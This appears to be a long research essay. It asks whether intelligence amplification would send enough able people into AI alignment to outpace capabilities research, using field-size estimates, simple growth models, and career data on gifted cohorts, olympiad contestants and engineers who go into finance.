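If only 2% of a cohort of 100,000 enhanced people went into alignment, that would be 2,000 people, more than three times as many as now work on technical AI safety by the best available count. Someone could therefore accept most of the pessimistic case and still be hopeful. On this view, the number of exceptional people who end up in alignment matters more than what the average member of the cohort does. Alignment would gain 100 recruits from one in a thousand of a cohort of 100,000, the same number as from one in ten of a cohort of 1,000.

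Fewer researchers work on AI alignment than an outsider might assume from how much people argue about AI risk online, as *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* points out. Benson-Tilsen writes in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that nobody knows how to make an aligned AGI, or how to persuade nearly everyone not to build AGI for a hundred years, because nobody has had the right ideas.

He also argues that good outcomes generally take more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how, and what to do afterwards. It is easier to pile up nuclear material until it melts down than to get usable energy from it. He concludes that extra brainpower should help people achieve difficult good things more than it helps them cause disasters. The examples suggest that a safe AGI takes more understanding than a dangerous one. But nobody has built a dangerous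 AGI yet, and building one may also require new ideas, especially from speculative (Blue) research.

In the discussion under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), a count of people in the field, McAleese compares how many people different problems needed, from one for Newton's law of gravitation to about 400,000 for the Apollo programme. He thinks alignment is closer to projects like the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers. He got these figures from ChatGPT, so they are rough.

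If alignment is more like gravitation, percentages hardly matter. Suppose each exceptional recruit had a 1% chance of finding the missing idea, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them found it would be:

20 recruits: 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

100 recruits: 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The 1% is invented, but neither result depends on how many of the recruits' classmates went into finance. Classmates who went into capabilities research would matter, because they would shorten the time available.

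### The break-even ratio

Let A be the number of people now in alignment and C the number in capabilities. A cohort of N enhanced people sends a share a into alignment and a share c into capabilities. Alignment then grows by aN/A and capabilities by cN/C, so alignment grows by the larger percentage when:

aN/A > cN/C, or a/c > A/C

Both fields grow by the same percentage when the ratio of alignment entrants to capabilities entrants is A/C. This break-even ratio does not depend on the size of the cohort.

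Take 1,000 enhanced people, with A = 600 and C = 10,000. If 2% choose alignment and 20% choose capabilities:

Alignment: 20 / 600 ≈ 3.3%

Capabilities: 200 / 10,000 = 2%

Alignment grew faster even though ten times as many people chose capabilities. The break-even ratio is 0.06, so 12 entrants would have been enough for alignment to grow as fast as capabilities did with 200. The shares are made up, and the calculation assumes that alignment employers could hire everyone who applied.

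People were making this argument long before amplification was a live topic. A commenter on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013) wrote that the field was so small that even a small absolute gain in money, influence or intellectual power should matter more than a relatively large absolute change in the rest of AI research. ("FAI" is "friendly AI", an older term for AI with good values.)

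### How large the two fields are

The 600 is McAleese's 2025 estimate of about how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety. An FTE is one full-time worker or the same amount of part-time work. He estimated another 500 FTEs in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical. He looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published research, then made an intuitive guess. His revised technical total is 604 FTEs at 67 active organisations.

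The non-technical staff don't belong in A, since alignment research is technical. Some of the 604 may not belong there either, because the list includes AI security companies. But McAleese concedes that he may have missed many people at large AI companies who work on safety only some of the time. He lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 15 at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind, though one reader thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. The technical list also includes only one group in China, at Peking University.

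Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising. In 2022 he put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, and in 2025 he put it above 100. If today's estimate is wrong in the same way, the reader suggested, the true number is 50% to 100% higher. McAleese replied that a change of method could explain part of the rise. He used to assume that each organisation grew steadily from one person, but now he assumes it has had its current number of staff in every year since it was founded. The new method gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, which is surely wrong. The change of method makes the undercount look less severe, but it also inflates the numbers for early years, so his estimated growth rate of 21% a year is probably too low.

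An undercount of that size would change the result of the worked example. If alignment had 1,200 people, 20 recruits would expand it by 1.7%, less than the 2% growth in capabilities. The two fields would grow at the same rate if alignment had 1,000 people.

C is even less certain, because nobody seems to have published a comparable count of capabilities researchers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development between January 2010 and February 2026. But that figure counts vacancies over sixteen years and includes jobs fine-tuning and deploying AI systems, many of which probably do little to bring AGI closer. So 10,000 remains an assumption. If the true number is below 6,000, capabilities grows faster than alignment in the example. If it is 100,000, capabilities grows by only 0.2%.

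Nobody appears to have repeated McAleese's count in 2026, but at 21% growth, his 604 would have become about 730 within a year. For children not yet born, the fields' sizes in 20 years matter more. A reader of McAleese's post suggested that capabilities was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If alignment grew at 21% and capabilities at 35% for 20 years, the break-even ratio would fall from 0.06 to below 0.01, which would make it easier for alignment to grow by the larger percentage. But alignment would by then have about 27,000 people, and 20 recruits would add less than 0.1%. Neither rate is likely to last that long, but if alignment keeps growing, a small share of the cohort will matter less by the time its members are old enough to work.

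### When extra people add less

The calculation so far assumes that a 3% larger field makes 3% more progress, but how much extra people help depends on how far they can divide the work and combine the results. If two teams independently write the same paper, they have produced only one useful paper, as Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

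A simple way to include this is to let progress rise as headcount to some power below 1. With a power of 0.6, doubling the staff raises progress by 52%. With a power of 0.3, it raises progress by only 23%. Give capabilities the 0.6 and alignment the 0.3, and the worked example becomes:

Alignment: (620 / 600)^0.3 ≈ 1.010, a gain of 1.0%

Capabilities: (10,200 / 10,000)^0.6 ≈ 1.012, a gain of 1.2%

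The order reverses even though the same people made the same choices. For small additions like these, the break-even ratio doubles (0.6/0.3) from 0.06 to 0.12, so alignment would need about 24 recruits instead of 12.

The difference is much greater in a large cohort. With a million enhanced people and the same shares, alignment would have 34 times its present staff and 2.9 times its present progress, while capabilities would have 21 times its staff and 6.2 times its progress. To match that 6.2-fold progress, alignment would need about 264,000 recruits, which is more than a quarter of the cohort and more people than went into capabilities.

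The exponents are illustrative. Trammell writes that a closely related quantity, how quickly better technology lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, has "barely been studied". He also thinks it implausible that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion, regardless of how many there already are. A field can use only so many people at any one time. Capabilities companies might have little for the last 100,000 recruits to do, so the million-person example probably exaggerates their advantage.

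### Why alignment might absorb people badly

Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that alignment is harder to divide among researchers than capabilities work. In capabilities, one idea often makes others possible. For example, different people can try a new training method with different architectures and datasets. Capabilities researchers can also borrow from neighbouring fields, because faster chips or a finding in neuroscience may help them build some kind of mind, while alignment needs a specific, safe kind.

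Ideas in alignment more often rule approaches out. Benson-Tilsen compares this with the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mathematicians have proved that whole families of methods cannot settle it. A newcomer who doesn't know those results will probably spend years on an approach that can't work. If alignment is similar, each recruit has to learn most of the known constraints before contributing, and recruits who search separately will tend to duplicate each other's work. He isn't sure that the history of P versus NP fits this account.

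Yudkowsky made much the same claim in 2013. He expected friendly AI to need more mathematics and insight, whereas people could cobble together an unfriendly AI from many pieces. Commenters objected that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that seems to need one mind. They added that a field with very little money probably still has easy gains left. In a later forum thread, *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*, someone pointed to an interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject the claim.

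The answer probably differs across areas of alignment. About 100 of McAleese's 604 FTEs are at organisations that test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and separate teams can test separate systems at the same time. Benson-Tilsen would reply that the most important problems only appear in actual AGIs, so tests on today's systems reveal little about them. If he is right, additional researchers would help least in testing, the part of the field that can most easily take them on.

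### More people or abler people

But amplification is supposed to make people more capable, as well as put more of them into research. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that if each person gets more done in a lifetime, one person can do in sequence what several people would otherwise have done in parallel, and that fields where work is hard to divide should benefit most. The same reasoning applies to amplification.

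Suppose a theory needs ten steps, each of which depends on the one before and takes an ordinary researcher two years. Ten ordinary researchers would still need 20 years to finish it, while one person who thinks twice as fast would need 10. An exponent of 0.3 on headcount therefore doesn't mean that alignment would gain little from greater ability.

Benson-Tilsen similarly thinks that alignment gains most from amplification that produces more extremely smart people, while capabilities also gains from people who are only somewhat smart. If so, the strength of the method would matter a great deal. For example, if only people with IQs above 156 could help with the hardest alignment problems, a 30-point gain would put about 4% of ordinary people above that mark, and probably only one of the 20 alignment recruits would be useful. With a 50-point gain, about seven would be useful. All 200 capabilities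 recruits might be useful in both cases.

Most of the present field might not count by this standard either, so a single recruit could matter more than it seems. McAleese's list has only 12 FTEs at active organisations he classes under theoretical AI safety or "agent foundations", the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals. One more person would enlarge that group by 8%, and seven by 58%. This is probably the best reason to think a small share could be enough. But the comparison is incomplete, because nobody has counted the theorists on the capabilities side. Benson-Tilsen thinks there is far more Blue research than alignment research, and he suggests that the many scattered groups doing Blue research could make a sudden advance if a new idea led them to work together.

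High intelligence might not be enough. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment research depends more than capabilities research does on patience, humility, the habit of looking for ways a design could fail, and the willingness to drop an interesting problem that doesn't help. If half the work requires these traits and amplification speeds up only the other half, even infinitely fast thinking could at most double the pace.

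Recruits who think alike would also contribute less than the same number who think differently. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He is discussing copies of an AI model, which are far more alike than enhanced people would be. But a cohort raised in one close community could share some blind spots, and then the chance that at least one of 100 recruits finds the missing idea would be lower than 63%.

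### Equal speed-ups in a race

Benson-Tilsen raises a further objection in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that applies even if both fields speed up by the same percentage. He assumes that alignment researchers are trying to build an aligned AI powerful enough to end the danger from unaligned ones. They would probably need the same capabilities advances as a careless developer, and would also have to solve alignment. He therefore expects a careless developer to succeed first at the present pace, and speeding everyone up equally would only make that happen sooner.

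Suppose that at today's pace capabilities researchers are 20 years from AGI and alignment researchers are 40 years from a solution. If amplification doubled both rates, AGI would arrive in 10 years and the solution in 20. For both to arrive at the same time, alignment research would have to go twice as fast while capabilities research stayed at today's pace.

Alignment also gains little from growing only slightly faster than capabilities. In the first version of the worked example, where progress rises in line with headcount, alignment speeds up by 3.3% and capabilities by 2%, so AGI would arrive in 19.6 years instead of 20. Alignment would finish before then if it had been less than about 20.3 years away at the old pace. The cohort would therefore change the outcome only if alignment had been going to finish within about three months after AGI. With the exponents of 0.3 and 0.6, the cohort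 would instead set alignment back about two weeks relative to AGI. A larger cohort would have larger effects, but the break-even ratio shows only which field gains more, not whether alignment would finish in time.

A general speed-up also leaves less time for other safeguards. Benson-Tilsen thinks regulating AI depends less on new ideas than on explaining the danger, giving people time to take it in, and negotiating. Most of the people who would have to do this are alive now and would get little or no enhancement, so if AGI arrived in 10 years rather than 20, they would have half as long to do it.

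Yudkowsky used this kind of reasoning in 2013 against the idea that economic growth would help by producing more geniuses. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, he warned that there would also be more geniuses working on unfriendly AI, which probably needs fewer steps that must be done one after another. He wanted the deadline to be 2055 rather than 2035.

Under the shutdown that he and Soares now propose, the break-even ratio would no longer matter, and a few dozen exceptional people with decades to work might be enough. But a shutdown would be much easier to enforce against large data centres than against Blue research, which needs no special equipment. Enhanced people who liked that kind of theory could keep working on it, and Benson-Tilsen thinks such research is what brings AGI closer in the long run.

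## Where profoundly gifted people have worked

The pessimistic view rests partly on the claim that gifted people already go mostly into finance and technology. Psychologists have followed several groups of very able American children into middle age, and two economists have traced thousands of former International Mathematical Olympiad contestants. Their records let us check part of the claim.

### The top 1 in 10,000 at age 33

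SMPY selected its ablest cohort solely for a high SAT score, in either mathematics or verbal reasoning, before age 13. It did not select for interest in science or good character, so the cohort is a fair model for Benson-Tilsen's assumption that anyone who wants enhancement can have it. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006) surveyed 286 men and 94 women from the cohort in 2003 and 2004, when their average age was 33.6. The response rate was more than 80%.

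Just over half of the 380 had a doctorate, counting medical and law degrees (51.7% of the men and 54.3% of the women), compared with 1% or 2% of American adults. About half of the group's doctorates came from top-ten American universities. Twenty people had an MBA, 19 of them from a top-ten business school.

Of the 360 people with a recorded occupation, 45.8% were scientists, engineers or teachers in higher education. Adding medicine and law brings the total to 59.4%. The other 40.6%, about 146 people, had other jobs, often executive or administrative ones.

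Finance workers must fall within that 40.6%, along with everyone in other kinds of business, the arts and government, so most of the 360 did not go into finance. A majority in finance and technology combined is harder to rule out, because an engineer at a chip company and a professor of chemistry both count toward the 45.8%. A majority would be 181 people. If half of the 146 people in the 40.6% worked in finance or technology, another 108 would have to come from the 165 scientists, engineers and teachers, or about two thirds of them. That seems too many, because the 165 include the academics, but the published categories don't exclude it.

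A minority of the cohort was already very well paid. Lubinski and colleagues compared its members with 586 people who in 1992 were first- or second-year graduate students in top American engineering, mathematics and physical science programmes. Almost none of the former graduate students earned $250,000 or more, but such incomes were noticeably more common in the SMPY cohort, mostly among men. High earners often held senior management jobs, such as corporate vice president.

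The graduate students had already chosen science, and most of them stayed. At an average age of 35, 69.3% were scientists, engineers or teachers in higher education, compared with 45.8% of the SMPY cohort. More of them also held patents (26.6%, compared with 14.5% of the SMPY cohort and 19.0% of the SMPY members who had qualified on mathematics). Yet the graduate students were probably less able on average than the SMPY cohort, since their test scores put them closer to the top 1 in 200 than to the top 1 in 10,000.

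This suggests that selecting people who already want to do science puts more of them into science than selecting for extra ability. Yudkowsky and Soares would recruit a team for its motives, which is closer to how the graduate students were selected. If enhancement were openly available, an enhanced cohort would probably spread across more careers, as SMPY's did.

But SMPY's members did very well in the academic jobs they took. They were about as likely as the graduate students to have a tenured or tenure-track post at one of the top 50 American universities. Among those with such posts, 21.7% of SMPY's members were already full professors, compared with 6.5% of the graduate students, who were almost two years older.

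The balance between mathematical and verbal ability also affected which fields people chose. Lubinski and colleagues surveyed 320 cohort members at age 23. In the mathematically tilted group, 69% had taken or planned a first degree in mathematics, engineering, computing or the physical sciences, compared with 29% of the verbally tilted group. For graduate degrees in the same subjects, the figures were 34% and 8%.

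So about half of the mathematically tilted people who studied these subjects as undergraduates did not plan to take a higher degree in them. Some of them planned to go into law or medicine, and others presumably became programmers or engineers, who can earn a good living without a doctorate. Today, a brilliant student could join an AI company straight after an undergraduate degree, and a survey of doctorates would miss them.

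### From 38 to 50

Vanderbilt University's *Who Rises to the Top?* (2014) summarises what SMPY's researchers found when they searched online for the jobs and achievements of the cohort's 320 members, who were then about 38. Of the whole group, 11.3% had tenure somewhere and 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university. Others worked for Fortune 500 companies, large law firms and hospitals.

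The same summary gives 142 doctorates among the 320, or 44%, which is hard to reconcile with the survey at age 33. About 199 of the 380 people in that survey, who included the 320, had a doctorate. If both counts were right, about 57 of the other 60 would have had one. At age 50, about 53% of respondents had a doctorate, so 44% is probably an undercount.

The search at 38 gives the best evidence in these records for the claim about technology. Of the 320, 117 had contributed to software or held patents, about twice as many as the 59 who had published in refereed science or engineering journals. Since only 49 held patents, at least 68 had contributed to software, about a fifth of the cohort, most of whom had chosen their careers before the web became popular. But some of these contributions could be programs written in their spare time rather than as part of a career.

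Their output was very uneven. According to Vanderbilt University, seven people won nearly $20 million of the cohort's $25 million in research grants, and three people made 44% of the software contributions. If enhanced people's output were similarly uneven and 2% of them went into alignment, the value of their work would depend heavily on which people they were. Grants are a poor measure of ideas, though, because laboratory work is often more expensive than theory.

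The best-known members aren't typical. Vanderbilt profiles the mathematician Terence Tao and the economists Susan Athey and Colin Camerer, who are all professors, but only about one member in nine had tenure. Athey was also Microsoft's chief economist at the time, so a survey that recorded only one job per person would have missed part of her career.

SMPY surveyed the cohort again in 2017 and 2018, when its members were about 50. The 263 men and 71 women who replied made up 69% of the original sample. About a fifth of them, 66 people, held a job that experts had judged comparable in standing to a tenured post at a research-intensive university:

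- 36 had such a post themselves
- 11 were attorneys at major firms, agencies or other organisations
- 8 were top executives at Fortune 500 companies
- 7 were leaders in medicine, such as heads of major hospital divisions
- 4 held senior government posts.

Professors outnumber corporate executives by more than four to one, but the list favours academia. It doesn't count partners in trading firms, founders of successful small companies or outstanding programmers. It also leaves out the other 268 people, many of whom presumably had good jobs that didn't meet the standard.

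Median income at 50 was $170,000 for men and $101,000 for women. Among people working full time, it was $176,000 and $148,000. These figures are roughly two to three times the national medians, which were $56,000 for men and $44,000 for women in 2017. They also show that the very high incomes that stood out at 33 were not typical of the cohort. Among the former graduate students, the median was $150,000 for men and $105,000 for women. SMPY's surveys also covered both groups' values and life priorities, which may explain some of their career choices.

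### The Duke replication

SMPY's findings might have reflected one unusual group of children. To test this, *When Lightning Strikes Twice* examined 259 people from a separate programme, Duke University's Talent Identification Program. According to *Duke TIP and SMPY* (2016), a blog post that quotes from the paper, the researchers searched the SAT records of more than 425,000 participants who had enrolled before 1995, using the same cut-offs as SMPY.

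By age 40, 37% of the Duke group had doctorates and 9% held patents. Tenure was less common than in SMPY's cohort. 7.5% had it, including 4.3% at research-intensive universities. Many others were senior leaders in large organisations. As in SMPY's cohort, the balance between mathematical and verbal ability predicted what people went on to do. *When Lightning Strikes Twice* concludes that even profoundly gifted people "primarily do what they are best at".

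The general pattern held, but the rates were lower. The difference in doctorates is too large to be chance if SMPY's rate was 52%, but could be chance if it was 44%. The difference in tenure at research-intensive universities comes from about 24 people in one group and 11 in the other, so it could easily be chance. SMPY also relies on questionnaires, which successful people may be more willing to answer. It seems safer to treat SMPY's figures as the upper end of a range.

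The table compares the two groups with the former graduate students and with SMPY's less selective cohorts. Most of the percentages combine separate figures for men and women.

| Group | People | Age | Doctorate | Tenure at a research-intensive university | Patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMPY, top 1 in 10,000 | 380 | 33 | 52% | – | 14.5% |
| SMPY, top 1 in 10,000 | 320 | 38 | 44% | 7.5% | – |
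| SMPY, top 1 in 10,000 | 334 | 50 | 53% | 10.8% | 15.9% |
| Duke, top 1 in 10,000 | 259 | 40 | 37% | 4.3% | 9% |
| SMPY, top 1 in 200 | 491 | 48 | 39% | 5.1% | 12.6% |
| SMPY, top 1 in 100 | 1,159 | 53 | 30% | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| Graduate students in science and engineering | 525 | 50 | 80% | 13.7% | 34.7% |

### Whether destinations change with ability

According to the second of the three views, greater ability changes what people choose. These records can show whether more able people choose different careers in general, but not whether greater ability affects the choice to work on alignment.

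Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report that even within the top 1% of ability, people in the highest quarter are much more likely than those in the lowest to earn a doctorate, hold a patent or reach the top 5% of incomes. They found similar differences after controlling for people's level of education and the quality of their universities. There is no sign of a level beyond which extra ability stops making a difference.

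But those outcomes include a high income as well as a doctorate. At about age 50, 3.4% of SMPY's top 1 in 100 had tenure at a research-intensive university, compared with 10.8% of its top 1 in 10,000. The share who were top executives at Fortune 500 companies was 0.5% in the first group and 2.4% in the second, which is a proportionally larger increase, though from very small numbers. About 2% of each group were leaders in medicine. Senior government posts were less common in the more selective group, at 1.2% compared with 2.6%, but the 1.2% represents only four people.

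Ability seems to help people reach the top of several different careers without steering them strongly toward any one. This is some evidence against the view that greater ability would turn people toward alignment. It is also some evidence against the view that it would turn them away, because the abler cohort didn't abandon research for better-paid work.

The income figures need some care. Median income for men was $140,000 in the top 1 in 100 and $170,000 in the top 1 in 10,000, but SMPY surveyed the first group about five years earlier. The national median for men rose from $51,000 to $56,000 in that time. Raising the earlier figure in proportion gives:

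$140,000 × 56 / 51 ≈ $154,000

So about half of the $30,000 gap disappears. A hundredfold difference in rarity went with roughly 10% more pay for the typical man.

Opportunity can matter more than ability. In the study that the psychologist Lewis Terman began around 1920, which followed 1,528 children from about the top 1%, 27% of the men and 4% of the women earned doctorates. Lubinski and colleagues set these figures beside those for two later groups at the same level:

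| Study | Began | Men with doctorates | Women with doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terman | 1920 | 27% | 4% |
| Project Talent | 1960 | 30% | 5% |
| SMPY, first two cohorts | 1970s | 28% | 24% |

The men's rate barely changed in half a century, while the women's rate rose sixfold. That happened because universities and employers had started to let women in, not because the women in SMPY were that much more able than those in Terman's study. Someone who looked only at Terman's women might have concluded that gifted women had little interest in research, and an observer in 2003 could have made the same mistake about gifted people's interest in alignment.

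Even so, men and women tended to take different jobs. *Gifted Men and Women Define Success Differently*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes SMPY's two oldest cohorts, who scored in about the top 1% in mathematics. Men were more likely to be chief executives or to work in information technology, science or engineering. Women were more likely to work in general business, schools or health care, or to be homemakers. Men and women were about equally likely to work in finance, medicine or law. According to *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014), 2.4% of these two cohorts were attorneys at major firms or organisations, although everyone had been selected for mathematical ability.

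An enhanced cohort would presumably have about as many girls as boys, whereas men made up three quarters of SMPY's top 1 in 10,000. Giving each sex equal weight lowers the share with patents at age 50 from 16% to 12%, and the share with a publication in the physical sciences, engineering or mathematics from 24% to 18%. The share with doctorates rises slightly, to about 55%. This may overcorrect, because many of the women qualified on verbal ability and so had less reason to choose a technical field.

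### Mathematics olympiad contestants

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual competition for school students. Each country sends up to six contestants, who solve six problems worth seven points each. For a country the size of the United States, a team of six is roughly one contestant for every 600,000 people born in a given year, though small countries are far less selective. Contestants have also spent a lot of their free time on mathematics, which shows the taste for puzzles that Benson-Tilsen thinks could draw people into AI.

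In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Agarwal and Gaulé searched public databases of mathematics doctorates and published papers for all 4,710 people whose last olympiad was between 1981 and 2000. About 22% had a doctorate in mathematics, and a third of those doctorates came from one of the world's top ten departments. One percent had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a considerable honour, and 0.2% had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

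Even in a group chosen for mathematics, only 22% took a doctorate in it. The rest did not necessarily go after money, since some may have taken doctorates in other fields, such as physics, economics or computer science, and become professors. Slightly more than half of the contestants had not won a medal, and about half came from low- or middle-income countries, where research jobs can be scarce.

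People with higher scores were more likely to stay in mathematics. In Agarwal and Gaulé's 2018 version of *Invisible Geniuses*, each extra point went with 2.6% more papers and 4.5% more citations. Ten extra points, compounded, would give:

Papers: 1.026^10 ≈ 1.29, or 29% more

Citations: 1.045^10 ≈ 1.55, or 55% more

This is partly because high scorers more often became mathematicians and partly because they did more as mathematicians. Here greater ability does correlate with choosing research. But a high score could also reflect a greater love of the subject, which would produce the same result.

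Agarwal and Gaulé also compared contestants who narrowly won a medal with others who narrowly missed one. The medallists did not go on to do noticeably better, which suggests that the recognition itself did not encourage people to become mathematicians. Since a medal is also a public sign of exceptional ability, this is weak evidence against the idea that people who know they are enhanced might choose their careers differently. However, learning that their parents had paid to enhance their intelligence would probably affect people more than winning a bronze medal.

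Olympiad success strongly predicts reaching the very top of mathematics. Agarwal and Gaulé found that a gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten department. Former olympiad medallists won 14 of the 26 Fields Medals awarded between 1994 and 2018. These findings support the third view, that a few exceptional people could be enough, at least in a field where progress is made much as it is in mathematics. They are weaker evidence about whether such people would leave mathematics for something else.

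### The contestants who disappeared

Agarwal and Gaulé focused mainly on where contestants came from. A contestant from a low-income country produced 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than a contestant with the same score from a rich country. If contestants from developing countries had been as productive as equally talented ones from rich countries, the whole group would have published about 10% more papers.

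Much of the difference arose because fewer people from poorer countries took doctorates. They were less likely to take one at home, where departments were often weak, and no more likely to take one abroad. This looks more like a shortage of places than a lack of interest. A willing alignment researcher would face the same problem if nobody were hiring.

The economists Agarwal and Gaulé searched online for the current jobs of the 2,272 medallists and sorted them into university mathematics, other academic subjects, information technology, finance and other industries. Medallists from developing countries were less likely than other medallists to work in university mathematics, and no more likely to work in other academic subjects or hold prominent industry jobs. They were more likely to have no prominent career that the economists could find.

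This seems to count against the idea that talented people leave mathematics mainly for better-paid work. But the method would not distinguish someone who worked for a secretive trading firm and had no online profile from someone who had given up on a career. High pay may also draw people away from research mostly in rich countries, where there are more highly paid jobs.

### Careers chosen before alignment was a profession

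SMPY's most able cohort turned 22 in the early 1990s, when hardly anyone could have made a living from alignment research. Even in 2016, when they were in their late forties, there were between fewer than 50 and a little over 100 technical AI safety researchers worldwide, according to McAleese's estimates. If we found no such researchers in the cohort, we could infer very little about what its members would have chosen if the jobs had existed.

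The records are hardly more informative about work on AI capabilities. The methods behind today's AI systems took off around 2012, when most of the cohort were in their early forties. Some may have moved into the field since then, but changing careers at 45 is a different decision from choosing one at 22. The share of scientists and engineers can't be divided into alignment and capabilities, so these records don't provide the break-even ratio.

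The samples are also too small to detect the shares that matter to the third view. Suppose that none of the 380 people in the survey at 33 had gone into alignment, even though the jobs existed. The true share could still be as high as about 0.8%, because a share of that size would leave nobody in such a sample about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.008)^380 ≈ 0.05

In an enhanced cohort of 100,000, 0.8% would be 800 people, more than the 604 full-time equivalents McAleese counted in the whole field. So even if the career records included no alignment researchers, such a cohort could still more than double the field.

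The records give a rough idea of how many people alignment might be able to recruit. If an enhanced cohort of 100,000 chose occupations as SMPY's cohort had by age 33, about 46,000 would be scientists, engineers or teachers in higher education. For 2,000 people to work on alignment, roughly 1 in 23 of these would have to choose it. That is a high share for such a small field, but nobody would have to give up medicine, law or business.

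Of the 320 SMPY members surveyed at age 23, 78% were white and 20% Asian, and 95% had taken part in accelerated education. Lubinski and colleagues found that nearly half had skipped a grade. Most also had access to American universities. A gifted child in a country with few research jobs might end up elsewhere, as many of the olympiad contestants did, and so might an enhanced child.

By age 50, almost a third of SMPY's original sample had stopped answering its questionnaires. At 12, these people had scored lower on mathematics and higher on verbal reasoning than those who kept replying, so the remaining sample probably overrepresents people who went into technical work.

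Younger olympiad medallists would be more informative than any of these groups. Someone who competed in 2016 and graduated in 2020 would have known they could choose between a trading firm, an AI company, a doctorate and an alignment group. The most recent contestants in Agarwal and Gaulé's study competed in 2000. A similar online search for medallists from the past ten years, with separate categories for alignment and capabilities, would measure the choice directly, although it would again have trouble finding people whose employers prefer them to keep a low profile.

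## How far pay and funding move talented people

New graduates choose an occupation and usually an employer, and those who go into research also choose a topic. Money seems to sway some of these choices much more easily than others. Evidence that it draws engineers into banks is therefore a poor guide to whether a grant could draw a professor into alignment.

### Engineers who go into finance

Economists have studied finance more closely than any other rival to research for people with technical ability. In *Returns to Talent and the Finance Wage Premium*, Célérier and Vallée (2015) used French engineering schools to measure how much extra finance pays for that ability. Most applicants spend two years preparing for a national exam, which has more than 80 hours of tests over three weeks. The schools admit them by rank, so the school someone attended shows roughly how well they did. École Polytechnique,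 the most selective, takes about the top 1.5%. Célérier and Vallée sorted the schools into ten groups by selectivity and matched them to pay surveys from 1983 to 2011, yielding 198,886 usable responses.

Engineers in finance earned 25% more than similar engineers elsewhere, and the gain went mostly to graduates of the more selective schools. Each step up the ten groups raised pay by 6.3% in finance and by 1.9% in the rest of the economy. For the least selective group, the remaining premium was 2.4%, which could be chance. For the top group, nine steps higher, these figures imply a ratio of pay in finance to pay elsewhere of:

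1.024 × (1.063 / 1.019)^9 ≈ 1.50

So an engineer from the top school could expect to earn about 50% more in finance. This assumes that every step adds the same percentage, but the steps near the top appear to add more, so 50% is probably too low.

Among graduates of the same school, those who finished younger earned more, and the difference was larger in finance. (Finishing late often means that a student needed another year to pass the exam.) This suggests that the pay differences don't arise only because selective schools teach more finance or supply better contacts. Célérier and Vallée also followed 15,256 people across several surveys. Those who moved into finance got a pay rise of about 25%, and its size again depended on the school. Célérier and Vallée (2019) repeat the main finding in the published version and report that pay for talent has also risen faster in finance than in other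 sectors since the 1980s.

The abler people are, the more pay they give up by staying out of finance, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes enhanced people will do research for modest pay. However, the premium reflects how few people can do the work. If amplification produced tens of thousands of people as able as the top 1.5%, banks wouldn't have to pay so much more for them. Even with the premium, only about 2% of the French engineers surveyed worked in finance.

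Pay by rank shows how strong the financial incentive is, but not who responds to it. Shu (2016), in *Innovating in Science and Engineering or "Cashing In" on Wall Street*, studied this among people who earned bachelor's degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1994 and 2012. An earlier version, *Are the "best and brightest" going into finance*, reports that among science and engineering majors, higher grades predicted more patents in the long run but a lower chance of taking a first job in finance. According to eFinancialCareers (2016), which covers jobs in the industry, Shu had data on 3,769 graduates. Of those in the top quarter by grades, 6.5% went into finance, while those in the bottom quarter were 2.5 times as likely to do so as everyone else.

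In a passage in Quartz's *People who work in finance had worse grades, took fewer classes*, Shu writes that finance hires the people best suited to it, who are not MIT's best future scientists and engineers. Finance employers may put more weight on social skills and less on analytical ones.

So finance seems mostly not to have taken the MIT graduates best suited to research. This is reassuring, but less so for profoundly gifted people. Students who already plan to go into banking have less reason to work for top grades, so their grades may partly be a result of that plan. Even students in the bottom quarter at MIT are very able. Shu's finance figures also cover only first jobs, so they would miss a mathematician who took a doctorate and then joined a trading firm, which is probably the more relevant route for someone like an olympiad medallist.

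Swedish data also support Shu's conclusion. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since you're so rich, you must be really smart*, used official records that include people's scores on cognitive and non-cognitive tests. Pay in Swedish finance rose enormously, but they found no sign that the industry was attracting abler people than before, either on average or at the top. They also conclude that neither a change in who works in finance nor a change in the reward for talent can explain the rise in pay, whereas Célérier and Vallée think the reward for talent explains most of it. Perhaps the countries differ, or the French exam measures ambition and stamina that the Swedish tests miss.

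It can change the number of recruits, though. Just before the 2008 recession, almost a third of the MIT engineering majors entering the workforce had jobs lined up in finance, according to the Daily Herald. This is much higher than Shu's 6.5%, but it counts only engineers going straight to work at the peak of the boom. Shu found that when the crisis came and the jobs disappeared, some students switched from management or economics to science and engineering. About half of the 2006 MIT seniors who went straight to work joined finance or consulting, but by 2016 the largest field was information technology, according to the MIT Alumni Association's *Info Capture*.

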